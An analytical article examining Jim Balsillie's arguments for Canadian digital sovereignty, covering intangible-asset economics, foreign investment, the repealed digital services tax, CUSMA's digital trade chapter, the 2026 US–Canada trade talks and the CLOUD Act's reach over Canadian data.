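# Jim Balsillie on Canada's digital sovereignty under United States pressure

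## Who is Jim Balsillie, and what economic argument lies behind the call for sovereignty?

Digital sovereignty is a country's ability to decide under its own law who controls its data, computing, software and online platforms. One of its best-known advocates in Canada is Jim Balsillie, who for two decades helped run Research In Motion (RIM), the Ontario company that made the BlackBerry phone. He argues that Canada must own and govern its data, artificial intelligence and intellectual property instead of relying on American technology companies. He had been making this argument for at least ten years when the tariff dispute of 2025 brought it to the centre of Canadian politics.

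Balsillie, an accountant with a Harvard MBA, joined RIM in 1992, when it had eight or nine employees, and ran it jointly with its founder, Mike Lazaridis. Sales reached almost US$20 billion in 2011. He left the following year after the new chief executive, wanting to protect handset sales, dropped his plan to put BlackBerry's messaging service on other makers' phones. Other accounts of RIM's fall give more weight to its slow response to the iPhone and its shared leadership. In the Canada School of Public Service's *Reflections by Jim Balsillie* (2026), an hour-long interview released in May, he said that RIM had dozens of intellectual property disputes open at any one time, and that foreign governments pressed it over technical standards, the location of its servers and police access to messages. The US State Department "kind of saw us as an American company" and took RIM's side. Balsillie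 concluded from this that successful firms and their governments work as a unit. He thinks Canadian officials trusted in international rules and never noticed that this was happening.

He has also founded or funded several organisations. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank on global governance, dates from his years at RIM. The Council of Canadian Innovators (CCI), which he co-founded with the investor John Ruffolo and chairs, lobbies for Canadian-owned growth companies. The Digital Governance Council began as a forum where chief information officers could agree on what to buy and to which standards. The Centre for Digital Rights is the most personal of them, for issues where, he said, "I could do what I wanted". The newest is the Canadian SHIELD Institute, which CCI launched with C$10 million from Balsillie, according to BetaKit's *CCI launches Balsillie-backed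 innovation policy institute Canadian SHIELD*. Its first chair, Patrick Spence, had worked at BlackBerry for more than 14 years (McIntyre, 2025, *Former Sonos CEO Patrick Spence to chair Balsillie-funded think tank*). These bodies have their own staff and positions, and Balsillie does not speak for all of them, but their agreement with him is weak confirmation of his views because he founded or funded them. In 2022 he attacked Bill C-27, the Trudeau government's proposed privacy and AI law, for treating privacy as an obstacle to profit rather than a right.

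### The jacket, the landlord and the branch plant

Balsillie starts from intangible assets, which are non-physical things of value, such as patents, designs, software and data, that depend on legal or practical control. Taki Sarantakis, who conducted the Canada School interview, asked him to explain them using the jacket he was wearing. Balsillie answered that whoever made it got perhaps $50 and whoever sold it got a lot more. The owner of the design holds what he calls a negative right, the power to stop anyone else from copying it. Every jacket takes labour to sew, but the owner collects on that right with each sale without having to repeat the design work.

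Income of this kind is economic rent, meaning income from owning something others must pay to use, beyond what it takes to keep it in use. The Canadian Shield Institute's *The Spooky Intangible Assets That Haunt our Economy* (2026) gives an everyday example. Tylenol costs more than the chemically identical generic, but people still buy it, and the price difference is income from the trademark.

Balsillie gives the fullest version of the theory in a March 2022 speech, the Empire Club of Canada's *Canada Needs a Revived Economic Council to Thrive in the 21st Century* (2022), which contrasts two kinds of economy. In the older one, companies win by producing efficiently at scale and selling for less, and countries trade on comparative advantage. If one country makes cups and another makes saucers, each doing what it does relatively better, both gain, even if one of them is better at making both.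 In the newer economy, companies win by owning an idea and shutting others out, which Balsillie calls absolute advantage. He adds that trade agreements since the late 1980s have widened the owners' reach by writing intellectual property rules into trade law. He put it more bluntly in a January webcast, reported in *Canada must make a course correction immediately* (Lowey, 2026): "Somebody needs to be the landlord [and] somebody needs to be the tenant."

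This argument is about half right. A patent does let its owner charge well above cost, and a country that owns few patents will pay out more than it collects. But comparative advantage still applies. A Canadian hospital that licenses American software gains if the software is worth more to it than the fee, and Canada still does best by specialising in what it gives up least to produce. The profits above cost, which economists call rents, change how countries divide the gains from trade. That is a good reason for Canada to want a bigger share, but it doesn't make the whole system win-lose. Economists call trying to capture these rents strategic trade policy, and its standard weakness is that other countries can try it too, and can retaliate.

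Balsillie next considers spillovers, the benefits that an investment brings to the wider local economy, such as suppliers, skills and tax revenue. He grants that the old branch plant, a Canadian operation owned and directed by a foreign company, produced plenty of them, but he sees far fewer from a software company's Canadian office. A factory brought technology and managers, bought parts nearby, paid tax on its output and exported it. "What's Facebook's supply chain in Canada?" he asked Sarantakis. He says foreign technology firms keep senior management and ownership at home and use their Canadian offices as cheap development or sales shops, through which data, patents and profits leave the country. Lowey reports that strict non-compete and confidentiality clauses also stop employees from taking what they learn to Canadian companies.

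Balsillie says that public research also leaves Canada. Ottawa spends C$7.5 billion a year on it but has no coherent system for keeping the resulting rights in the country. He cites foundational AI work at the University of Toronto, and battery research at Dalhousie University that Tesla now uses. He calls an idea an innovation only if somebody sells it ("It's not innovation until you get money"), so by his standard a country can lead in published research and still fail at innovation.

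Canadian governments announce foreign investments by the number of people they will employ, but to Balsillie what matters is who owns the patents, earns the profit and controls the data. He also thinks the investment totals mislead. If a foreign company announces a $5 billion plant and $4 billion of that is its own machinery or technology, most of the "investment" is "a sale for their companies". He warned that the jobs may not last either, pointing to Toyota's plan to bring humanoid robots into its plant in Woodstock, Ontario. His favourite example of a bad investment is the electric-vehicle battery industry, where he puts the federal commitment to foreign-owned plants at C$57 billion. In *Canada’s multi-billion dollar bet on EV battery plants is 'disastrous' policy* (Ivison, 2025), he called the subsidies to companies like Volkswagen a "catastrophically disastrous move".

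National accountants would partly agree with Balsillie about the machinery. Buying an imported machine doesn't change Canada's GDP, because the accounts add its price as investment and subtract it as an import. But his calculation leaves out the extra output that workers in Ontario produce with the machine once it is installed, some of which becomes Canadian wages and tax.

### "Canada's problem is Canada"

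None of this began with Donald Trump. In January 2016, while Barack Obama was president, Balsillie (2016), in *For Canadian innovators, will TPP mean protection*, asked whether the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact among twelve countries, would protect Canadian inventors or colonise them. Canadians had invented the touch screen, the Ebola vaccine, the internet search engine and YouTube, he wrote, and foreigners were making the money. (The list was generous. YouTube started in California.)

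His economic nationalism goes back further, and its earlier form served his company's interests. When the bankrupt equipment maker Nortel was selling its wireless business in 2009, RIM warned that losing Canadian ownership could harm the national interest. *Jim Balsillie, Canadian Economic Nationalist* (2009), a post on the blog Past Speaks, pointed out at the time that RIM also hoped to buy the business. The companies in CCI would likewise profit from much of what he now recommends, which is a reason to check his numbers but does not make his argument wrong.

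In April 2025, less than a week before a federal election dominated by Trump's tariffs and talk of a "51st state", Balsillie appeared on a podcast hosted by Taylor Owen of McGill University. Machines Like Us' *Canada’s Problem Isn’t Trump. Canada’s Problem Is Canada* (2025) takes its title from his thesis. According to Owen, Balsillie argues that Canada has clung to an outdated economic model for thirty years and let corporate interests capture its politics. The evidence is that GDP per person is about 70% of the American level and productivity growth has been dismal for years. Both problems predate Trump's return to office. In McGill University's summary, *Taylor Owen Interviews Jim Balsillie* (2025), the cause is decades of "political complacency and corporate capture".

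Balsillie's claim about slow growth is hard to dispute, since a tariff imposed in 2025 cannot explain a productivity record that was already poor in 2015. He went further at the Canada School, saying that Trump had done "exactly what Biden has done", only more loudly. He said Joe Biden kept Trump's trade measures, cancelled the Keystone pipeline, and added "Buy America" purchasing rules and trouble over lumber and the Line 5 pipeline. In his view Biden did Canada no favours, "nor should he".

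The list is mostly fair, although it was Michigan's governor, not Biden, who tried to close Line 5. It supports Balsillie's view that American presidents of both parties put American industry first, but his comparison doesn't account for Trump questioning whether Canada should be a country. Prime Minister Mark Carney has called the present moment "a rupture, not a transition", in a speech excerpted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada Hedges Against the United States, With Jonathan Berkshire Miller*. Hausmann and Protzer (2026), in *Building Canada's post-US economy*, date the first substantial Trump tariffs on Canada to 2018, when they covered steel and aluminium. The second round covered dozens of goods, with a later exemption for those that complied with CUSMA, the North American trade pact. When trade talks collapsed in August 2026, American demands had reportedly reached Canada's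 cultural policy and its trade with third countries, according to The Walrus' *Seven Experts on How Canada Survives Trump's Trade War* (2026). Biden made no such demands and never suggested annexation. Balsillie seems to have recorded the interview in late February, judging by the news he mentions, so he had not seen the talks fail.

### The 92% and the trillion dollars

Balsillie's talks rely heavily on two figures. The first is the share of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, that consists of intangible assets. He put it at 91% in 2022, over 90% in January 2026, and 92% of US$55 trillion later that year at a Toronto town hall held by the technology news site BetaKit.

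The figure almost certainly comes from Ocean Tomo, an American firm that advises companies on intellectual property. Its series runs from 17% in 1975 to about 92% at the end of 2025. Ocean Tomo subtracts a company's net tangible assets from its stock market value and calls the remainder intangible, without counting or appraising any patents. The remainder includes patents, software and brands, but also skilled staff, market power, hopes for future profit and investor enthusiasm. A company with $10 billion of tangible assets and a market value of $100 billion is 90% intangible by this measure. If its share price halves, it becomes 80% intangible, though it still owns the same things. *The Value of Corporate Intangible Assets Worldwide*, from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reports a 16-fold rise in the global total since 1996 and attributes part of it to rising share valuations.

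The shift toward intangible value is real, and Balsillie quotes the 92% figure correctly when he calls it a share of stock market value. It does not mean that 92% of the American economy is intangible, and it is not direct evidence about Canada. He stretched the figure in the Canada School interview when he spoke of "these rents, which are now 90% of the value" of the index. That treats all intangible value as rent, but much of it is the ordinary return on money that companies spent on research and training.

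For his second figure, Balsillie told the town hall that if Canada had kept pace with American growth over the past 15 years, it "would generate roughly a trillion dollars more in national income per year". BetaKit does not say whether he meant Canadian or American dollars, or whether he was comparing total growth or growth per person. Whether the claim holds depends on both. Canada's population grew by about 22% between 2010 and 2025, roughly twice the American rate, so its total output kept up with American growth far better than its output per person did. The table shows three versions of the calculation, based on round figures from the two countries' national accounts and population estimates and a Canadian GDP of about C$3.2 trillion in 2025.

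| Growth, 2010 to 2025 | Canada | United States | Extra yearly income if Canada had matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total GDP, after inflation | about 35% | about 42% | about C$170 billion |
| GDP per person, after inflation | about 10% | about 29% | about C$550 billion |
| Total GDP in current US dollars | about 44% | about 104% | about US$1 trillion |

If Canada had matched American total growth, it would be about 5% richer (1.42 divided by 1.35), which is far less than a trillion dollars. Per person, the shortfall is about 17%, or some C$13,000 a year. Only the last row reaches Balsillie's figure, partly because the Canadian dollar fell from near parity with the American dollar in 2010 to about 72 US cents in 2025. American inflation also raises the figure. A falling currency does hurt anyone buying American chips or cloud services, but a Canadian who earns and spends in Canadian dollars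 has not lost income on that scale. The per-person shortfall in the middle row is the most important figure. It is about half of what Balsillie claimed, if he meant Canadian dollars, but still an enormous loss.

In the 2022 speech Balsillie asserted "a direct causal relationship" between the state's failure to understand intangibles and Canada's GDP per person, but his evidence is mostly that the two happened together. Oil prices also collapsed in 2014, which hit Canada harder than the United States, and the population later grew faster than the stock of buildings and equipment. He also cites an OECD projection that Canada will be the worst-performing advanced economy until 2030 and for three decades after, but a forecast does not test his explanation. In January 2026 he said that output per person had been shrinking by 0.4% a year since 2020. It has risen recently. Xinhua's *Canada's GDP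 rises 0.5 pct in Q3* (2026), relaying Statistics Canada, gives increases of 1% in the second quarter of 2026 and 0.4% in the third, which do little to narrow a gap of 17%.

### Is foreign investment the culprit?

The Carney government is taking the opposite approach. In September, Brownell (2026) reported in *Foreign investment could give investors a say in Canada’s critical infrastructure* that the government was seeking investors from the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, China and the United States, with a goal of $1 trillion over five years.

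The economic case for doing so is serious, and it begins with the same productivity gap that worries Balsillie. Workers produce more when they have better equipment and methods, and a foreign company brings both without waiting for Canadians to save the money. It has usually beaten rivals at home before expanding abroad, so its methods tend to be better than the local average. Some of its employees later leave and start companies. Founders can raise money more easily when investors know that a foreign company may later buy the business. Foreign entrants also force sheltered local firms to compete, which may be what Canada needs most. In GZERO Media's interview *Trudeau’s former right-hand man thinks Trump 2.0 will be harder*, one speaker blamed weak productivity on Canadian sectors that "face no competition" and on the bloated companies that result. Much of the benefit of software also goes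 to its users. A Canadian manufacturer that uses an American program to run its warehouse better becomes more productive, even though it doesn't own the program.

Balsillie replies that this argument applies to factories. Officials "thought a foreign firm is as good as a Canadian firm", he said, because that was roughly true of brickworks and pulp mills. Where the value lies in patents and data, he argues, contracts stop employees from taking knowledge with them, there are few local suppliers to learn anything, and the profits go to the owner's home country. On sheltered firms, he agrees that Canada has "monopolistic supplier structures" that push up costs, but he rejects the idea that its entrepreneurs are lazy. He told the town hall that they have got where they are "with the wind at your face". He answers the point about users by saying that a business adopting AI may face a demand for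 payment from one of the holders of more than two million patents on AI applications. This is his weakest reply, because a licence fee reduces the gain from a useful tool but would have to be very large to cancel it.

The Canadian Shield Institute takes a milder line than its funder. In *The Value of Foreign Direct Investment in the New Economy* (2026), it accepts that good foreign investment adds capacity. It objects that the official total groups together a new mine, a minority stake in a toll highway, and the purchase of a software company for its patents. The total includes any cross-border holding with at least 10% of the votes. Canada screens large takeovers for "net benefit", but by the institute's count the government has only ever formally blocked two on that test. These distinctions are useful, and they suggest judging takeovers of patent-rich companies differently from new plants.

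The paper's headline comparison is much less useful. Canada's stock of foreign direct investment equals 82% of GDP, compared with 27% for Germany, and the institute asks why Canada's economy isn't doing three times better. No economist claims that it should be. The comparison doesn't show how Canada would have done with less foreign investment, which is the relevant question. The 82% also seems inconsistent with the paper's other figure, a stock of just over C$1.6 trillion, which is about half of Canada's GDP. Presumably the two sources value the same holdings differently.

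Two of Balsillie's supporting claims, both involving Ireland, are easy to disprove. He has said at least twice that Microsoft Canada's headquarters is in Ireland, but its head office is in Toronto. He may have been thinking of the Irish subsidiaries through which Microsoft has long run a large part of its business outside the United States, but booking profits in Ireland doesn't put a company's headquarters there.

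He also told the Canada School that no developed country orients its economic strategy to foreign branch plants. Ireland has done so for decades, with low corporate tax and a state agency devoted to attracting multinationals, and it became rich. Singapore did much the same. Foreign companies' profits and patents inflate Irish GDP so much that the country's statisticians publish a separate measure of national income that excludes them. That measure is far lower, but it still shows a wealthy country. Ireland's record does support Balsillie in one respect, because multinationals moved patents there as well as jobs, and the Irish treasury taxes the income from those patents.

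## What did Balsillie say about the digital services tax and the US pressure that followed?

Canada is in the opposite position to Ireland, because an American company can sell advertising aimed at Canadians, or take a cut of sales between Canadians on its website, and report most of the profit in another country. Ottawa created the digital services tax (DST) to collect some revenue from these companies anyway. It cancelled the tax in June 2025, under threat from Donald Trump, a day before the first payment was due.

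### A tax on revenue

The Trudeau government announced the tax in 2020 as a stopgap until countries could agree on a common one, and Parliament enacted it in 2024. Companies would owe 3% of what they earned from Canadian users through online marketplaces, social media, targeted advertising and the sale of user data. Moscrop explained in *Digital services tax brawl?* that the tax was aimed at companies that earn more than about C$1.1 billion a year worldwide. The first C$20 million of Canadian digital revenue was exempt, so a company with C$500 million in that revenue would pay 3% of C$480 million, or C$14.4 million.

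The law also applied retroactively from 2022, so the payment due on 30 June 2025 covered three years, or about C$43 million for a company whose revenue had held steady. The government expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, according to Geist's *Canada's DST Debacle a Case Study of Digital Strategy Trouble*.

Because the tax is charged on revenue, it takes a larger share of profit from companies with thinner margins. If the company in the example makes a 30% margin on its C$500 million, the tax takes just under a tenth of its profit. At a 5% margin it takes more than half, and a company losing money owes the same C$14.4 million. Lawrence Zhang of ITIF, an American technology think tank partly funded by large technology companies, made this objection when he welcomed the cancellation. He also objected to the backdating and the risk of taxing the same income twice, and predicted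 that Canadian consumers and businesses would bear most of the cost. Google's earlier decision to add a 2.5% charge to the bills of companies advertising to Canadians supports this to some extent. His claim that the tax shielded domestic firms is only partly true, because it applied to Canadian companies too, though very few were big enough to owe it.

### Four days in June

On 12 June, the Canadian Venture Capital and Private Equity Association and five other business groups asked Prime Minister Mark Carney to pause the tax, according to BetaKit's *Canada pulls Digital Services Tax to avoid stalling US trade negotiations*. The government said it would go ahead. On Friday 27 June, Trump called off trade talks, describing the tax as a "direct and blatant attack" on American technology companies, and threatened new tariffs within a week. Beatty and Hampson (2025), in *The Digital Services Tax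 Standoff*, called it an "own goal" to start collecting the tax during delicate negotiations.

Carney phoned Trump on Sunday night. Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) announced that collection of the tax would stop, that legislation to end it would follow, and that the two leaders were aiming for a deal by 21 July. On Monday the White House press secretary said Carney had "caved". The Canada Revenue Agency rejected payments that some companies had already sent.

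The Act remained law for another nine months, until the Parliament of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) repealed it on 26 March 2026. The repeal is retroactive to 20 June 2024, the day the tax became law, and entitles anyone who had paid to a refund with interest. The law now treats the tax as if it had never existed, and a future government that wanted one would need a new Act.

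### "Because he can"

Balsillie said at the time that Trump was "exerting power and leverage over Canada because he can". Wealth Professional's *Hours before the first payments, Canada "caved" on the digital services tax* quotes him and adds, in its own words, that he saw the core issue as Canada's broader capacity to defend its economic decisions rather than the tax itself. He did not defend the tax in that comment.

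Balsillie talked about power, but CCI, the lobby group he chairs, took a position on the tax itself. Its president at the time, Benjamin Bergen, said the group had "long supported" the tax, but that dropping it was the right decision if formal negotiations resumed. CCI's other founder, John Ruffolo, was glad to see the tax go. He called it "dumb" and thought ordinary Canadians would end up paying. In December, BetaKit's editor-in-chief, Douglas Soltys, reported that Bergen was leaving CCI to run the venture capital association that had co-written the June letter against the tax.

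Trade and revenue figures support Balsillie's point about leverage. The tax would have raised about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada was selling close to C$600 billion of goods a year to the United States, about three-quarters of its goods exports, so an extra US tariff of 0.25% on those goods would raise as much as the tax. Britain, which sends about a sixth of its goods exports to the United States, kept its own digital services tax and still got a trade deal in 2025. Its lower reliance on the US market may not protect Britain for long. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country with such a tax and singled out the Europeans, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump threatens 100% tariff penalty* (2026).

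It's less clear that the episode supports Balsillie's remedy. Carney's position was weak that weekend because Canada depended on selling cars, oil and lumber to the United States, and more Canadian patents would not have changed that within days. Over a longer period they might, because customs officers can't collect a tariff on a software licence. But the United States can also apply pressure without tariffs. That same June, Congress was considering a "revenge tax" on investment income paid to foreigners from countries, including Canada, whose taxes the United States considered unfair.

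### Did Canada get anything for it?

Julian Karaguesian, an economist who once advised the finance ministry, thought Carney had handled the digital services tax well. He argued in CP24's *‘Mini-win’ for Canada as digital services tax dropped, expert says* (2025) that Carney had made dropping the tax look like a concession by keeping it until the last minute. Karaguesian was as worried as Balsillie about sovereignty, and said the White House was telling its allies that they had no control over their own domestic policy.

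But a concession is only worth making if it brings something in return, and Carney did not answer when reporters asked what Canada had received. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said Canada "gave up what was a non-trivial card" merely to get back to where the talks had been. In *Ignoring the Warning Signs* (2025), he wrote that officials had dismissed warnings about retaliation for years, and he described a habit of talking tough to technology companies, daring them to respond, and then looking for a way out when they do. Yet Geist also found the cancellation understandable, given how much a broad trade deal was worth. These positions are consistent if the mistake was made years earlier, when Ottawa chose a tax it would not be able to keep.

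The people whose general aims were closest to Balsillie's wanted to spend the tax revenue on Canadian technology. OpenMedia's *Canada cannot afford to concede more to foreign tech giants* (2025), an open letter to Carney and his finance minister, asked the government to find another way to tax the companies' profits and to spend the proceeds on "homegrown alternatives". Its signatories included Taylor Owen, who had interviewed Balsillie on his podcast in April, but not Balsillie himself. The Act had never reserved the revenue for Canadian technology, so the letter was proposing a new policy as much as defending the old one.

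A year later, the trade lawyer Lawrence Herman judged that Canada had "gained nothing". In *We Should Have Pulled the Plug on CUSMA Talks Earlier* (2026), a memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank, he argued that Ottawa should have postponed the tax and made a final decision depend on the trade talks. "Nothing" is a little harsh, because negotiations did restart, but they didn't produce a deal by 21 July. Smith notes in The Logic that Trump halted them again in October, this time over an Ontario television advertisement that used Ronald Reagan's words against tariffs.

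Ottawa also had something close to the postponement Herman wanted. In October it had stopped collecting the tax but had not yet repealed it. It could have left the Act in place until talks resumed, but it put the repeal into its budget legislation. Herman concedes that avoiding these mistakes might not have changed the outcome, and Mexico's experience suggests he is right to be cautious. Mexico had given Washington much of what it asked for on security, migration and Chinese imports, according to Duncan Wood of the Wilson Center in Brookings' *USMCA fails to renew* (2026), but it didn't get its trade agreement renewed either.

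### From one tax to control over data

In December 2025 the Trump administration published a National Security Strategy that promised to restore American preeminence in the Western Hemisphere. It presented this as a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the 1823 warning to European powers to stay out of the Americas. When Soltys, who once worked for Balsillie, phoned him about something else, Balsillie couldn't stop talking about the doctrine. He called it "a declaration of hemispheric dominance" and said no country was more affected than Canada. He said surviving it would take a "tremendous reorientation" of national priorities towards controlling data, AI and intellectual property.

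Balsillie thought Ottawa was still pursuing the "status quo". The autumn budget's new rules for stablecoins, a kind of digital currency, convinced him that the government was willing to write frameworks. He thought the problem was that it didn't understand the intangible economy. He dismissed its support for intellectual property as "small and token at best".

Balsillie exaggerated when he put Canada first among the countries affected. The strategy's pages on the hemisphere are mostly about migration, drug cartels and Chinese ownership of infrastructure, which concern Latin America more than Canada. But they also call for agreements that give American companies sole-source contracts, especially in countries that depend heavily on the United States. A Canadian official planning to buy cloud computing from a Canadian supplier had good reason to take that part seriously.

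The US Trade Representative made a more specific complaint on 31 March 2026, in its annual report on foreign trade barriers. It objected to a proposal from Shared Services Canada, the federal government's technology department, for buying cloud services. The proposal would require suppliers to keep all data in Canada. Neither they nor their parent companies could be subject to foreign laws that let another government obtain the data without Canada's written consent. The second condition is aimed at the CLOUD Act, an American law that can be used to obtain data held abroad. In *Heads They Win, Tails We Lose*, Geist wrote that countries trying to protect themselves from it "are told the remedy itself is the barrier".

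Geist reported that this was the first time the catalogue had listed Canada for seeking greater control over its data. It was certainly a change from 2025, but the argument is older. The Canadian Shield Institute's *Canadian sovereignty is an American trade irritant* (2026) points out that in 2013, under Barack Obama, Washington objected to Canada's decision to keep government email inside the country. The institute also concedes that some Canadian measures do favour Canadian suppliers, and that Americans can fairly call these protectionism.

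### What CUSMA already forbids

Canada accepted limits on its digital policy when it signed CUSMA. Three rules in its digital trade chapter matter most here.

| Subject | What a government may not do | Exception in the rule itself |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border data (Article 19.11) | Stop or restrict businesses from sending data, including personal information, across the border | Measures for a legitimate public purpose, if they are no stricter than necessary and do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise a trade restriction |
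| Location of computing facilities (Article 19.12) | Make companies use or build data centres in the country as a condition of doing business there | None |
| Source code (Article 19.16) | Demand access to a program's source code, or algorithms in it, as a condition of selling it | A regulator or court may require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |

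All three are also subject to general exceptions for matters such as public order, health and privacy, borrowed from the World Trade Organization's 1995 services treaty. Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a fellow at the Law Commission of Canada, points out in Policy Options that the rule on computing facilities is stricter than its equivalent in the Trans-Pacific pact, which has its own exception for public policy.

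Article 19.12 is a problem for some of Balsillie's allies. In *Canada's Digital Sovereignty*, Ruffolo rejects "half-baked taxes" and proposes requiring anyone who sells digital services in Canada to host them on Canadian servers. Those servers would count as a taxable presence, like a warehouse, and the company would then pay ordinary corporate income tax. This design is simpler than a tax on revenue, but Article 19.12 prohibits a general requirement to host in Canada.

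Rahimian Bajgiran is most concerned about source code. He argues that Canadian regulators cannot audit the software that sets wages or screens job applicants until someone complains of harm. The text seems to allow a little more, since an "inspection" or "examination" need not wait for a complaint, though the word "specific" makes routine audits of a whole industry hard to justify. He also warns that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has asked for a new annex that would stop governments from requiring disclosure of how AI systems work internally.

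The chapter does not, however, cover government purchasing or data that a government holds. Ottawa can therefore require a Canadian-controlled cloud for its own records without breaking these rules, which may be why the Americans have attacked the plan in a report and in negotiations. They would need new commitments from Canada to stop it.

According to a June 2026 summary of *A worrying sign of tech blindness as USMCA talks approach*, Balsillie argues that Ottawa is repeating earlier mistakes by letting the United States shape the terms of the digital economy, with consequences for intellectual property and control over data. His argument has considerable merit, since Rahimian Bajgiran found that in the spring of 2026 Ottawa had no public position on the digital chapter and no AI law in force to defend, while American industry had already filed its requests.

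American policy has been less constant than Balsillie sometimes suggests, though. Joe Biden's administration opposed the digital services tax as firmly as Trump's, but in 2023 it stopped supporting rules of this kind on data and source code at the World Trade Organization. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, saw this change as a chance to remove some of CUSMA's restrictions, but Canada did not get them removed before Trump returned to office.

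### The talks collapse

The United States declined to renew CUSMA at its first joint review on 1 July 2026, citing the pact's "shortcomings" (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. declines CUSMA renewal, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*). Renewal would have extended the agreement for another 16 years. Instead, it stays in force for ten more years with annual reviews, unless one of the three countries withdraws with six months' notice. Christopher Sands of Brookings said that "July 2nd was just like July 1", but acknowledged that the uncertainty was discouraging investment in Canada and Mexico.

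By then Canada had made another digital concession. In June the government moved to end the payments that streaming services such as Netflix owed towards Canadian programming, and a court filing in July confirmed that the whole scheme was over. Trump nonetheless threatened 50% tariffs under the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930. In August, less than two hours before the tariffs were due to take effect, he announced a three-day pause and said there was a deal, subject to paperwork.

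The US Trade Representative's statement listed "digital trade alignment" as one of the terms, but Carney's statement that night named none. Appleton (2026), in *Reading the Trade War*, was somewhat irritated to learn about it from Washington. Geist (2026), in *Digital Trade Alignment*, expected it to include promises never to bring back the digital services tax or the streaming payments, along with the end of the Online News Act, which makes platforms pay for links to news. He also thought tighter rules on data were likely and could restrict the federal cloud plan and a similar one in Alberta. A treaty promise would bind later governments, which repealing a tax does not do.

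The deal fell apart on 21 August, after the last-minute demands on cultural policy and Canada's trade with other countries. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, later denied that the US had tried to dictate what Canada "shall" do in other trade agreements. The tariffs took effect, and within days Trump threatened a 50% duty on all cars and trucks by New Year's Day (BNN Bloomberg, *Trump threatens 50% tariffs on all cars, trucks by New Year’s Day*, 2026). No court had yet ruled on whether a president can use the 1930 law this way, and some lawyers consider the law obsolete, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Untested in court, Trump's new tariffs on Canada raise legal questions* (2026).

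Carney promised to retaliate "dollar for dollar" from 8 September. The retaliation covered C$27.6 billion of American goods, including networking equipment, electrical cabling and cooling systems. McLellan (2026), in *The trade war raises the stakes for Canada’s AI sovereignty*, pointed out that data centres need these goods. Canada had made domestic computing capacity more expensive by defending its sovereignty over trade.

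The Canadian Shield Institute complained in *We Need a Digital Strategy for the Trade War* (2026), published the day after the collapse, that whenever digital policy came up in the talks, Canada seemed to be conceding something to save car manufacturing or dairy. This is the institute's view, but it is close to Balsillie's. The record mostly supports it. Canada gave up the tax and the streaming payments, was reportedly ready to give up the Online News Act, and got the tariffs anyway. Nobody can know whether refusing would have brought the tariffs sooner.

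Steve Verheul, formerly Canada's chief trade negotiator, does not expect the pressure to ease. He told Karadeglija (2026), in *U.S. won’t drop digital issues in trade talks*, that it is difficult to write digital rules Washington won't call discriminatory, because so many of the largest companies are American. CUSMA's exemption for culture helps little because it lets the United States retaliate automatically whenever Canada uses it. Verheul advised working with allies that have the same problem. The dispute was still open in November, when Dominic LeBlanc, the minister responsible for Canada–US trade, briefed an advisory committee on the talks for the first time since the American midterm elections (BNN Bloomberg, *LeBlanc gives update on U.S. trade talks to Canada-U.S. advisory committee*, 2026).

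Canada has begun to follow Verheul's advice. In late October it concluded negotiations with the European Union on its first standalone digital trade agreement. Lawyers are still reviewing the text, but Geist (2026), in *Canada’s First Digital Trade Agreement*, expects it to follow the template of the EU's two earlier agreements. Ottawa started consultations on a Canadian model in 2022 but never published one.

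## Why does Balsillie see dependence on American cloud, AI and platform companies as a danger?

Five American companies held 60% of Canada's cloud computing market in January 2025, the political scientist Guillaume Beaumier wrote in Policy Options. The office software market was even more concentrated, with Microsoft holding 65% and Google 28%. A reliable total for federal spending on American cloud services is hard to find.

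Balsillie's general worry about this dependence is that "when there's power, there will be leverage," as he told the Canada School of Public Service. People often confuse three different dangers of dependence. American authorities could obtain Canadian data, Washington could order a company to stop serving Canadians, and foreign owners could keep the profits from Canadian data and research. Moving a server from Virginia to Montreal doesn't change who keeps the profits, and it protects data from American warrants less than many people assume.

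### Whose law reaches the data

Balsillie dealt with government demands for data at RIM, which sold encrypted messaging. He was rather forgiving about them in the Canada School interview, citing bombings in the Russian subway and the Emirates' fear of Iran and concluding that "nobody's a saint in it". He did not bring up the CLOUD Act, the American law at the centre of the Canadian debate. Jim Hinton, an intellectual property lawyer and a senior fellow at the think tank Balsillie founded, presses that point harder in National Magazine's *Canada’s uncertain digital future*, complaining that Americans can get Canadians' data "even if it's located in Canada".

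The act grew out of a drug investigation in which American prosecutors had a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Ireland. In 2016 an appeals court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to hand them over. Congress changed the law in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case. A provider must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020, *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*).

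According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), investigators can compel a provider to hand over data only if an American court has jurisdiction over the provider and the provider controls the data. Jurisdiction is easiest to show for a company located in the United States. An American parent company that can retrieve files from its Canadian subsidiary's servers will usually meet the second condition. If only the customer holds the encryption key, the provider can hand over only scrambled data, but many services, including most AI models, need unencrypted data to work.

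Investigators then need a warrant to get the contents of emails or documents. They must give a judge sworn evidence of probable cause that a specific crime took place and that the account contains evidence of it, and they must describe the data they want. They may need only a subpoena for basic records, such as a subscriber's name and address.

A provider can ask the judge to cancel or narrow the demand. The CLOUD Act added a ground for doing so when the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would risk breaking another country's law, but only if that country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the act. Britain and Australia have one. Canada began negotiating in 2022 but had not signed by the middle of 2025, so providers had to rely on comity, an older and vaguer doctrine under which a judge weighs the other country's interests. An agreement would also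 require Canada to lift legal barriers that keep Canadian companies from answering American orders directly. The customer may never get a chance to object, because a court can forbid the provider to mention the demand.

The Justice Department adds that many countries, including Canada, claim the same power over data stored abroad. This fairly answers the charge that the act is uniquely American overreach, but it is less reassuring in practice because few foreign governments keep their records with Canadian companies.

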